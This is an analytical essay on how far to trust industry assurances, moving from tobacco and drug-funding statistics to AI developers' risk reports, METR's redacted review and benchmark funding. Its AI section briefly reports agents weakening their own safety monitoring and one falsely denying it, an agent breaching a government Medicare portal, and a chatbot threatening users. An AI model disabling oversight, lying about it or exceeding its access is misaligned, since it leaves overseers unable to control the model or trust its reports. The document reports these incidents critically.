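Business groups argue that claimants' lawyers now produce research much as the tobacco companies did. The American Tort Reform Association's *The Junk Science Playbook* (2026) makes this case at length. The association lobbies for limits on lawsuits, and its report is a polemic, but several of its examples are based on court records.

A case much like Georgia-Pacific's involved April Zambelli-Weiner, an epidemiologist who co-wrote a study that became central to lawsuits claiming that the anti-nausea drug Zofran causes birth defects. Her company had received more than $200,000 for the study. To avoid testifying, she submitted an affidavit describing herself as a research scientist, without mentioning that she was a paid consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Judge F. Dennis Saylor objected to the whole sequence of a party paying a consultant to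 publish a study, hiring a second expert to rely on it, and then using confidentiality rules to hide the arrangement. The court ordered Zambelli-Weiner to produce documents about her relationship with the lawyers.

The lawsuits over the heartburn drug Zantac also began with a laboratory, Valisure, which reported that the drug could form NDMA, a substance that probably causes cancer in people. In one test, Valisure had heated the drug to 266°F (130°C), and in another it had added more salt than a person could survive. Emails showed that it had coordinated its tests with a plaintiffs' lawyer. Lawyers paid a second laboratory, Emery Pharma, $2.2 million, and in 2022 a federal judge excluded its results as unreliable.

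The association also criticises David Egilman, who challenged the McGill studies of chrysotile. He had testified in more than 600 cases and earned over $5 million by 2019, and in 2001 a Colorado court rejected his testimony as neither objective nor reliable. This is a good reason to check his claims about McGill, but it does not refute his objection about the unnamed mines, which anyone can confirm by reading the papers.

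The association's report is weaker where it attacks the World Health Organization's cancer agency as a centre of junk science. The association complains that the agency puts processed meat in the same category as plutonium, but the categories grade how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes.

Judges can avoid the contest between hired experts by appointing their own, though they seldom do. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show the implants caused the immune diseases many of the women had. Jurors who could not follow the immunology could at least hear from experts whom neither side had hired or picked for their conclusions.

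## How much each sign tells about whether an assurance is true

Most people who hear an assurance have no court-appointed panel to check it, so they have to decide for themselves how far to trust an expert whom the manufacturer may have paid. Reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke offer a rare chance to measure how reliable such experts' opinions are. Dozens of scientists, some with ties to the tobacco industry and some without, reviewed much the same evidence in the same years, and it is now clear which of them were right.

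### Reviews of second-hand smoke

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, compared 106 review articles published in English from 1980 to 1995. They counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" | Share |
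|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No known affiliation | 75 | 10 | 13% |

After adjusting for each article's quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio for finding no harm was 88.4 for authors affiliated with the tobacco industry compared with other authors (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to find no harm, which is a common mistake. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. Affiliated authors found no harm in 29 reviews and harm in 2, while other authors found no harm in 10 and harm in 65. That gives a very large odds ratio, but the affiliated authors' rate of finding no harm, 94%, is only about seven times the other authors' 13%.

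Affiliation was the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion. Articles without peer review were not clearly more likely to find no harm, according to the full figures in Bero's later chapter. The estimate for quality was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. A reader in 1995 would therefore have learned little from checking for peer review, and often could not have seen the affiliation, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

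### What an affiliated review was worth

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the evidence is a reviewer's statement that second-hand smoke is not harmful, and the calculation takes four steps:

1. Second-hand smoke is harmful, and affiliated authors called it harmless in 29 of 31 reviews anyway.
2. If it had been harmless, they could have called it harmless in 100% of their reviews at most.
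3. Their statement was therefore at most 1 ÷ (29/31), or about 1.07, times as likely if the smoke was harmless as if it was harmful.
4. For authors with no known affiliation, the same limit is 1 ÷ (10/75), or 7.5.

Someone who began with even odds that second-hand smoke was harmless should have been at most 52% sure of it after reading one affiliated review that reached that conclusion. One unaffiliated review with the same conclusion could have made her up to 88% sure. Even if all 29 affiliated reviews had been independent of one another, together they would have multiplied the odds by at most 6.9, which is less than a single unaffiliated review could have.

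So the right response to such an assurance is to ignore it. Treating it as evidence of harm would be a mistake, because that requires a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that affiliated authors were less willing to call a product harmless when it was harmless than when it was harmful. Nobody has suggested why they would be. A reader who thought second-hand smoke was probably harmful before reading an industry review should be almost exactly as confident of that afterwards.

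An admission of harm from the same authors would deserve much more attention. Two of the 31 affiliated reviews (6.5%) did not conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless. If affiliated reviews of a truly harmless product failed to call it harmless only 1% of the time, such a review would multiply the odds that the product is harmful by about 6.5.

The limit of 7.5 assumes that unaffiliated authors would always have recognised a harmless product. If they would have done so only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 4.5. The affiliated group was also small, with 29 of 31 reviews reassuring, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. At 79%, the limit for an affiliated review rises to about 1.27, which would raise a reader's confidence that the product is harmless from 50% to 56%.

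Some authors may also have found no harm first and attracted the industry's attention afterwards. If five of the 29 belong with the unaffiliated authors, that group called second-hand smoke harmless in 15 of 80 reviews, and its limit falls from 7.5 to 5.3. But the calculation is the same whether the money changed anyone's mind or only went to people who already agreed, because in either case the reader hears "not harmful" almost regardless of the truth.

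The first step matters most because the table shows only that the two groups disagreed. It takes other evidence to show which group was wrong. Someone who still thinks second-hand smoke is harmless could use the same table to argue that unaffiliated authors wrongly find harm 87% of the time.

### The smaller effect in drug trials

The funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, is far smaller in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as the others, and favourable results on whether the treatment worked 1.27 times as often. An earlier version of the review put the second figure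 at 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, so that figure seems fairly stable.

The comparable figure for the smoking reviews is about 7, not 88. That still leaves a large gap, which probably has several causes.

Many drugs work, and sponsored and independent researchers will usually agree about those that do, which pulls the average ratio towards 1. Barnes and Bero looked at a single exposure that was harmful, so every conclusion of "not harmful" was an error. Companies also tend to run large trials only on drugs that did well in earlier tests, so part of the 1.34 may reflect better drugs rather than bias.

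A trial also gives researchers less freedom to shape the conclusion than a review does. They have to follow a protocol, compare the drug with something and count what happens, often knowing that a regulator will see the data. AAFP adds that registries and stricter limits on conflicts of interest now restrain sponsors further. A reviewer can decide which studies to include and how much weight to give each one. Lundh and his colleagues found that the written conclusions of trials matched the results less often when a company had paid, so researchers have some of this freedom in trials too.

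Finally, a drug company whose drug fails can sell other drugs. The largest cigarette makers owned other businesses, but they relied heavily on cigarettes, and restrictions on smoking in public threatened sales of every brand.

A study can lose much of its value even at a ratio of 1.34. Suppose half of new drugs work, and independent researchers reach favourable conclusions on 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that do not. Suppose too that sponsorship turns 34% of unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones, which produces the ratio of 1.34.

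| Who paid | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a favourably reviewed drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent funder | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| Manufacturer | 87% | 47% | 1.8 | 65% |

In this example, a reader should discount the manufacturer's trial but still learn something from it. Lundh and his colleagues could not trace the extra favourable results to the usual weaknesses in method, and sponsored trials did slightly better than others on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). A checklist of good methods will therefore miss whatever causes the difference. The review is also much less informative about safety than about whether treatments work. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their combined ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible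 with no effect or a large one.

The effect can still be very large. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, against 7.7% of those the tobacco industry had funded. By the reasoning above, the industry's studies deserve almost no weight. But "potential harm" is a low standard, and if independent researchers would find it 95% of the time for nearly any inhaled vapour, their finding is not much evidence either.

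### Whether judging by source is a fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a claim because of its source. James Enstrom, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, accused critics of his tobacco-funded research of doing this. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007), he called their campaign ad hominem, meaning aimed at the person instead of the argument.

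The complaint that funding is irrelevant is right about arguments but wrong about testimony. If an accountant shows her figures, anyone can add them up, so it does not matter who pays her. But if she only reports that the books balance, who pays her matters a great deal, because the listener is relying on her to have said something different if they had not balanced. The likelihood ratio compares how likely she would be to give that report if the books balanced with how likely she would be to give it if they did not.

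Readers can check the arithmetic in a published study's tables, but they have to take the author's word that no other analysis gave a different result and that no unwelcome study went unpublished. Funding is a fair reason to distrust what readers cannot check. It should matter less when they can check more, which is why carmakers' money did little to discredit the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of air pollution data.

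The rule also has to apply to both sides. Enstrom pointed out that one of his critics, Jonathan Samet of Johns Hopkins, had testified against the cigarette companies in Minnesota and had not disclosed this when he wrote about second-hand smoke. That is a fair reason to want Samet's evidence and not only his opinion. The same applies to the claimants' X-ray readers who saw damage in nearly every film.

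### Enstrom and Kabat's study

The study that Enstrom was defending makes a good test, because its funding and its content suggest somewhat different answers about whether to trust it. In *Environmental tobacco smoke and tobacco related mortality in a prospective study*, Enstrom and Kabat (2003) used records of 118,094 Californians whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in late 1959. They focused on 35,561 people who had never smoked and had a spouse in the study, and followed them to the end of 1998. If second-hand smoke kills, those married to smokers should have died sooner.

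The women married to smokers had 0.99 times the risk of dying of lung cancer (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.37) and 1.01 times the risk of dying of coronary heart disease (0.94 to 1.08). Enstrom and Kabat concluded that the results did not support a causal link but could not rule out a small effect.

The funding looks bad. The Cancer Society paid for the early years, and a fund from California's cigarette tax paid for some of the later ones. The Center for Indoor Air Research, the tobacco industry's body for work on second-hand smoke, paid for the final follow-up and the analysis. The authors disclosed this in an unusually long statement, but did not mention that Enstrom had first asked the industry for money in 1975, or that tobacco executives on the Center's board had approved the grant. Enstrom says the industry had no part in conducting or writing the study, and nobody seems to have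 shown otherwise.

If an industry-funded study resembles the affiliated reviews, its conclusion should raise a reader's estimate that the assurance is true from 50% to 52% at most. The comparison is rough because an epidemiologist with a fixed set of death certificates has less freedom than someone writing a review.

Official reviews had estimated that second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20%, which lies well inside Enstrom and Kabat's confidence interval. Taken at face value, their lung cancer result for women is about twice as likely if second-hand smoke has no effect as if it raises the risk by 20%. That is mild evidence for no effect, far too weak to outweigh several dozen other studies. Their heart disease result is a more serious challenge, because the reviews had estimated an increase of 25% to 30%, and the top of the interval is 8%.

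The heart disease result therefore depends on whether a husband's smoking showed which women breathed smoke and which did not. In *Tobacco industry publishes disinformation*, a letter to the same journal, Thun (2003) argued on behalf of the American Cancer Society that it did not, because smoke was so common in the 1950s and 1960s that virtually everybody breathed it, whoever they had married. The researchers also had no information on whether the husbands still smoked between 1972 and 1999. Before the grant was made, an unsigned critique in the industry's files had warned that the proposal confused exposure to smoke with living with a smoker.

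Enstrom replied with a survey of survivors from 1999. Of the women who had never smoked and whose husbands had not smoked in 1959, 61.7% said they had never been regularly exposed to other people's smoke in work or daily life. It is possible to work out what each side's account implies. Suppose that regular exposure really does raise the risk of fatal heart disease by 25%, and that 90% of smokers' wives and 38% of other wives were exposed, roughly as the survey suggests. The study should then have found a ratio of

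(1 + 0.90 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.38 × 0.25) ≈ 1.12

which is above the top of the interval. If Thun is right, and the shares were more like 95% and 85%, the ratio would be about 1.02, almost exactly what Enstrom and Kabat found.

Neither man could settle which shares were right. Thun noted that the survey covered only 2% of the people in the original analysis, and that they were recalling events from up to forty years before. Enstrom and Kabat had a good answer to the point about husbands who quit, since they also found no effect from 1960 to 1965, when the information was fresh, but this did not answer the point about smoke elsewhere. Enstrom could also fairly say that Thun's objection applied to researchers who did find an effect, since they had often used the same measure. The objection would mean that those researchers had underestimated the danger.

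Someone who rejected the study because of its funding would have been about right on lung cancer but would have missed a reasonable question about how much second-hand smoke raises the risk of heart disease. Later estimates still centre on an increase of roughly 25%, but they vary widely, and the data are compatible with a much smaller one. Enstrom and Kabat went too far in calling it "premature" to conclude that second-hand smoke kills, because they were setting one study with a poor measure of exposure against a large body of other work. The journal had treated the question as open, and in the accompanying editorial, *Effect of passive smoking on health*, Davey Smith (2003) wrote that the effect remained under dispute.

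Thun's title attacked the source, but his letter itself was an argument about exposure that anyone could assess. Geoffrey Kabat was still objecting to the attacks two decades later. In *Much of what we've been told about secondhand smoke is wrong* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024), he complained that anti-smoking activists had cited the paper in the federal racketeering case as part of an industry conspiracy, and that this seemed designed to deter other researchers. He has a point that a scientist can take tobacco money without joining a conspiracy, but the companies could use his findings whether or not he had joined one.

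### The missing figure

Barnes and Bero's figures show how much to discount what a paid expert says, but not whether a company's behaviour is itself evidence of harm. That depends on how often companies behaved the same way when their products proved safe, which nobody knows.

Suppose lawyers edit scientific drafts at 90% of firms with a dangerous product. A regulator thinks a new product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and then learns that lawyers edited the drafts at the firm that makes it.

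| Firms with safe products where lawyers edit drafts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the new product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |

The tobacco and asbestos papers can help estimate the 90%, but not the figures in the first column, which determine whether to investigate.

This figure is hard to get from legal discovery, because courts mostly open the files of companies whose products are already under suspicion. Even when someone sues over a safe product, the case may end before the lawyers have exchanged many documents, or the parties may agree to keep them confidential.

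Historians also described the signs after reading the files of companies they already knew to be guilty. Searching millions of pages for habits those companies share will turn up some that innocent companies have too, such as worrying about headlines or marking letters confidential.

The case of silicone breast implants shows that damning memos can exist without the harm that people infer from them. In 1992 Dow Corning, the largest maker, released internal memos in which some of its staff had complained about inadequate safety testing. Many people took these as proof that the implants caused immune diseases, but the court's panel of scientists later found no good evidence that they did. The implants had other problems, including leaks and ruptures, so they are not a clear example of a safe product.

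Better evidence would come from the lawsuit files for products that people accused of causing harm but later research cleared. The sample would be biased, since a company that expects a lawsuit will involve its lawyers whether or not its product is dangerous, but it would still be better than having no comparison for tobacco.

### The same argument against vaccines

Opponents of vaccines often use the history of tobacco to argue that vaccine makers' assurances are worthless and that vaccines are therefore harmful. They point out that the makers pay for their own trials and that some have behaved badly over other products. Merck, for example, played down the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx, which it withdrew in 2004. American law also shields vaccine makers from most lawsuits, so fewer of their internal documents become public.

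The first half of that conclusion is too strong, though a cautious parent could reasonably ignore the companies' statements entirely. The second half does not follow, for the same reason that a tobacco consultant's review was not evidence that smoke was dangerous. A parent who ignores the companies' statements still has to judge from everyone else's evidence.

There is a lot of evidence on whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues in Copenhagen reported on 657,461 Danish children. Vaccinated children developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. Researchers in several other countries, with different funders and health systems, have found much the same.

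Another useful sign is whether the people giving an assurance have ever withheld one. In 1999 American health officials noticed that the first rotavirus vaccine was causing a rare bowel obstruction in about one in 10,000 vaccinated babies. They stopped recommending it, and its maker withdrew it just over a year after launch. Because these officials acted on so small a risk, their approval of other vaccines should count for much more than the conclusions of reviewers who found no harm 94% of the time.

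Critics who look for these signs in vaccine makers' assurances seldom look for them in accusations against vaccines. Andrew Wakefield started the MMR scare in 1998 with a paper on 12 children. He did not tell readers that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers was paying him, and the fees eventually exceeded £400,000. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. The payments alone would justify ignoring his opinion, but it took large studies to show that he was wrong.

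### Ranking the signs

Each sign can be a reason to discount an assurance, evidence that the product is harmful, or both. The table lists the signs in rough order of their total weight. The last two columns are judgements, because they can't be calculated without the missing figure.

| Sign | Can outsiders see it? | How hard is it to fake a clean record? | Reason to discount the assurance | Evidence of harm |
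|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding unfavourable results | Rarely, unless researchers register studies in advance | Easy without a register, hard with one | Very strong | Probably strong, since there must be something to withhold |
| A sponsor's right to veto or edit papers | Only if the contract is public | Easy, until the contract comes out | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Attacks meant to silence critics | Usually, apart from private threats | Fairly easy, by working through others | Moderate | Moderate, but weak if the critic is wrong and will not correct the error |
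| A shifting standard of proof | Yes, in old public statements | Hard | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Research commissioned for court | Often, in court records | Fairly easy, with a vague disclosure | Strong | Very weak, since both sides do it |
| Company funding alone | Less often than people assume | Easy, through an intermediary | Slight for a registered trial, near total for a tobacco review | Almost none |

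Funding is harder to see than its prominence in public debate suggests. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. Using public data, they found that 49% of the articles had authors with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journals' rules would cover, but only 20% of the articles indicated any tie. They also checked academic editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. The ties were mostly past collaborations and grants, so they do not show that the findings were wrong. But a reader who relied on disclosure would have taken many of these articles for independent work.

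The signs also tend to occur together. A company whose lawyers choose the projects will probably review the drafts and hold back bad results too, so multiplying the likelihood ratios of these three signs as if they were independent would exaggerate the case.

Withholding results is the strongest reason to doubt an assurance because it can make even sound studies misleading. For example, a sponsor might run twenty studies and publish only the four that found no harm. Outsiders are also less likely to notice this sign than any other. They can detect it more easily if they ask for a list of every study before the results are in. If a company refuses, its published studies are weak evidence for its assurance.

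A shifting standard of evidence is easier to check for, because that only requires searching the company's past statements, not a leak or court order. A company can avoid suspicion of shifting its standard by stating in advance what finding would change its mind, but this is hard to fake because someone may then produce the finding.

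## Looking for the same signs in AI developers

Several AI developers already say in advance what findings would change their plans. Their safety frameworks name levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or reconsider, so outsiders can later check whether they did. Developers also give assurances in other forms. A system card, released with a new model, describes the tests its developer ran. A risk report rates the dangers from a company's models as a group. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Executives also give assurances, often without evidence.

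In 2025, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the risk of two of its models committing sabotage was "very low but not negligible" (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR is an American nonprofit that tests AI models. For decades the cigarette companies made no such admission in public. But Anthropic owned the models, ran most of the tests and decided what to publish, so readers had to take a great deal on trust.

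### Money from technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, used the tobacco industry's history as a checklist for technology companies. They recorded which computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share funded, where known | Possible share of everyone |
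|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The ranges in the last column are wide because many professors did not list their funding. The lower figure applies if none of the unknown cases had company money, and the upper figure applies if all of them did.

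Researchers who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company money than AI researchers in general. This counts against the idea that companies singled out their most likely critics, though money spread across a field can still influence it. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a company tie, so this broader measure can't help a reader decide which of them to trust.

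They did not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, since no lawsuit had opened the companies' files. They also wrote that they had chosen tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. That was candid, but it is a reason to judge their figures separately from the comparison with tobacco.

Google said that its work with universities was not "driven by policy influence in any way". A former employee of its policy department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy. Google had questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group. Google therefore has little basis to object when others raise the same concern about research it funds.

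Company ties can build up in a field that depends on companies for its data, as they have in social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that, of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had recent ties to a platform company. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Academic editors were more likely than authors to have ties (34% against 21%), and none of the published articles disclosed an editor's tie.

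The researchers estimated that only about one article in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That figure is rough because they extrapolated the reviewers' ties from 82 people who had agreed to be named. A tie could be as slight as one paper written with a Microsoft employee. The researchers disclosed some links of their own, including Microsoft funding for a centre where two of them work and a paid talk at Amazon.

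The finding about topics matters more than the total. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves spread it. Industrial selection, distraction research or scientists' own interests could produce this pattern. Companies also control the data needed to study their platforms, so a researcher may study users because the company will not let her study the algorithm.

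### FrontierMath

A well-known case in AI concerned a test of ability, not safety. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

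OpenAI also owned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a check.

That check could have exposed a model that had memorised the answers. A model that could really solve only 10% of such problems would have about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 12 of 50 right, roughly the number needed to score 25%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version and let it use much more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

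OpenAI's control over the problems is a better reason for caution than the fact that it paid for them. Good tests are expensive to write, and it is unsurprising that developers pay for them. But a company that owns a test and holds most of the answers should not be the only one to report its model's score. Here OpenAI wanted to show that its model was powerful, so any bias would have exaggerated what the model could do.

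### Research that companies kept private

The strongest evidence that technology companies have withheld unfavourable findings concerns social media and virtual reality, not AI models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta staff members gave to the US Congress. The staff alleged that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children using its virtual-reality headsets.

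Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy, and said that its virtual-reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. The privacy explanation is plausible for some of the deletions, because American law restricts what companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It explains the alleged editing of findings less well. The number of approved studies also doesn't show how many Meta published, or whether it withheld any because of their findings.

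Earlier leaks give firmer evidence because they contain results. Meta's own researchers found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. This does not show that the feed caused the problems, since unhappy teenagers may look for such material. Independent researchers could help settle the question, but in a later collaboration on teenagers' well-being, Meta did not let the four outside laboratories ask what content the teenagers had seen.

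Meta also used different standards for good and bad effects, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. In one study of well-being, its researchers counted a benefit as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. In joint research with academics on the 2020 election, staying off the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Chance would produce such a result 1.5% of the time, but this rose to 7.6% after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, so they did not count it as significant. The correction was good practice, but Meta did not apply the same caution to the benefits.

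Google's record concerns AI more directly. In 2020 reporters obtained internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on some topics. That year Google also asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her. The paper came out a few months later, so Google's right to approve publication did not suppress the criticism, but other employees could see what had happened to Gebru.

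A company can also move on from a failure without fully explaining it. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a full report on what had gone wrong. Microsoft did say that very long conversations could confuse the chatbot, and it limited their length. That helped users but gave other developers little information about how to avoid the same mistake.

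### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just under 2 in a longer, private version that METR had read. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

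The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2. This was a much smaller omission than the cigarette companies made, but it concerned an important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

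METR published that review on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not fully accept METR's suggestion.

Alongside the review, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

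According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything from the published version that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

At Saranac the sponsors removed the finding about cancer and published much of the rest. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed much of the evidence for them. Anthropic's approach is far less misleading, because readers learn of the unwelcome finding and know that something is missing, but they cannot check the finding. METR's estimates from the published benchmark data alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR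 also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and readers cannot tell which interpretation they would have chosen.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is believable. In early 2026 METR assessed a different danger, that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The heaviest redactions therefore came where the evidence would have been most useful to competitors. But outsiders also need evidence on the speed of research to judge whether Anthropic is following its own safety policy.

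The same difficulty arose when Anthropic explained an earlier jump in its models' abilities. It attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, not to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". An honest company might well be in that position, but a dishonest one could claim to be, so the explanation should persuade readers only as far as they already trust Anthropic or its outside reviewers.

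### Bad news that developers published

AI developers have published a good deal of bad news about their own products, whereas the asbestos companies did not volunteer the results of the Saranac mouse experiments. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

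Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic did not have to disclose much of this, and found the report moderately encouraging as long as the company was not silently leaving out the worst. That is a large condition, but the disclosures are still some evidence of candor. A company trying only to reassure people would have little reason to announce that its filters had failed for eleven months, unless it expected the news to leak anyway.

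OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most were from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

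These are real admissions, but some came late. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That three-month delay is far shorter than the decades asbestos companies took, but it was still too long for anyone who needed to secure the portal.

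Nor does a list of 19 cases show how many others there were. Outsiders could estimate this if they found some incidents on their own. Suppose they learned of 10, and 5 of those were already on OpenAI's list. The list would then seem to catch about half of all incidents, so the total would be about

19 × 10 / 5 = 38

This is how biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Here it would probably undercount the incidents, because the ones outsiders notice are also the ones a company is most likely to admit. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside an AI company, could instead count the incidents in its files.

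### Demands for proof before regulation

Casper and his colleagues argue that recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could delay regulation, as similar calls once delayed tobacco regulation. Members of Congress who opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, wrote in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

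Casper and colleagues illustrate the resemblance by printing remarks about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side and inviting readers to guess which is which. The remarks do sound alike, but when a doctor made the tobacco remark to Congress in 1965, large studies had already shown that smoking kills. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so asking for more evidence is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

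One of their examples is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers. Five of them had company ties that readers of an article about regulation needed to know about, but the article did not disclose them. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and founders of several AI start-ups. The publisher later added a note that some authors had other affiliations, but did not name them.

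The article's argument was better than its disclosure. The researchers wanted strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, which is close to Bradford Hill's view that drastic measures need stronger proof. They also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, which would produce more evidence. The cigarette companies asked for more research too, but Casper's examples do not show the 17 researchers dismissing findings once they arrived.

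Casper and his colleagues' case is strongest for rules that mainly require companies to disclose what they know. If lawmakers reject such rules because they lack evidence of danger, companies keep the evidence that might change the lawmakers' minds. Newsom has done more than delay regulation, however. In 2025 he signed a different California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

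AI companies also took different positions on SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A shifting standard is easier to look for in a company's own assurances. Anthropic used to base its assurances partly on tasks that its models could not yet do. By August 2026, according to the security blog, the models had done so well on the company's best tests of research ability that those tests could no longer show the risk was low. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", though with less confidence.

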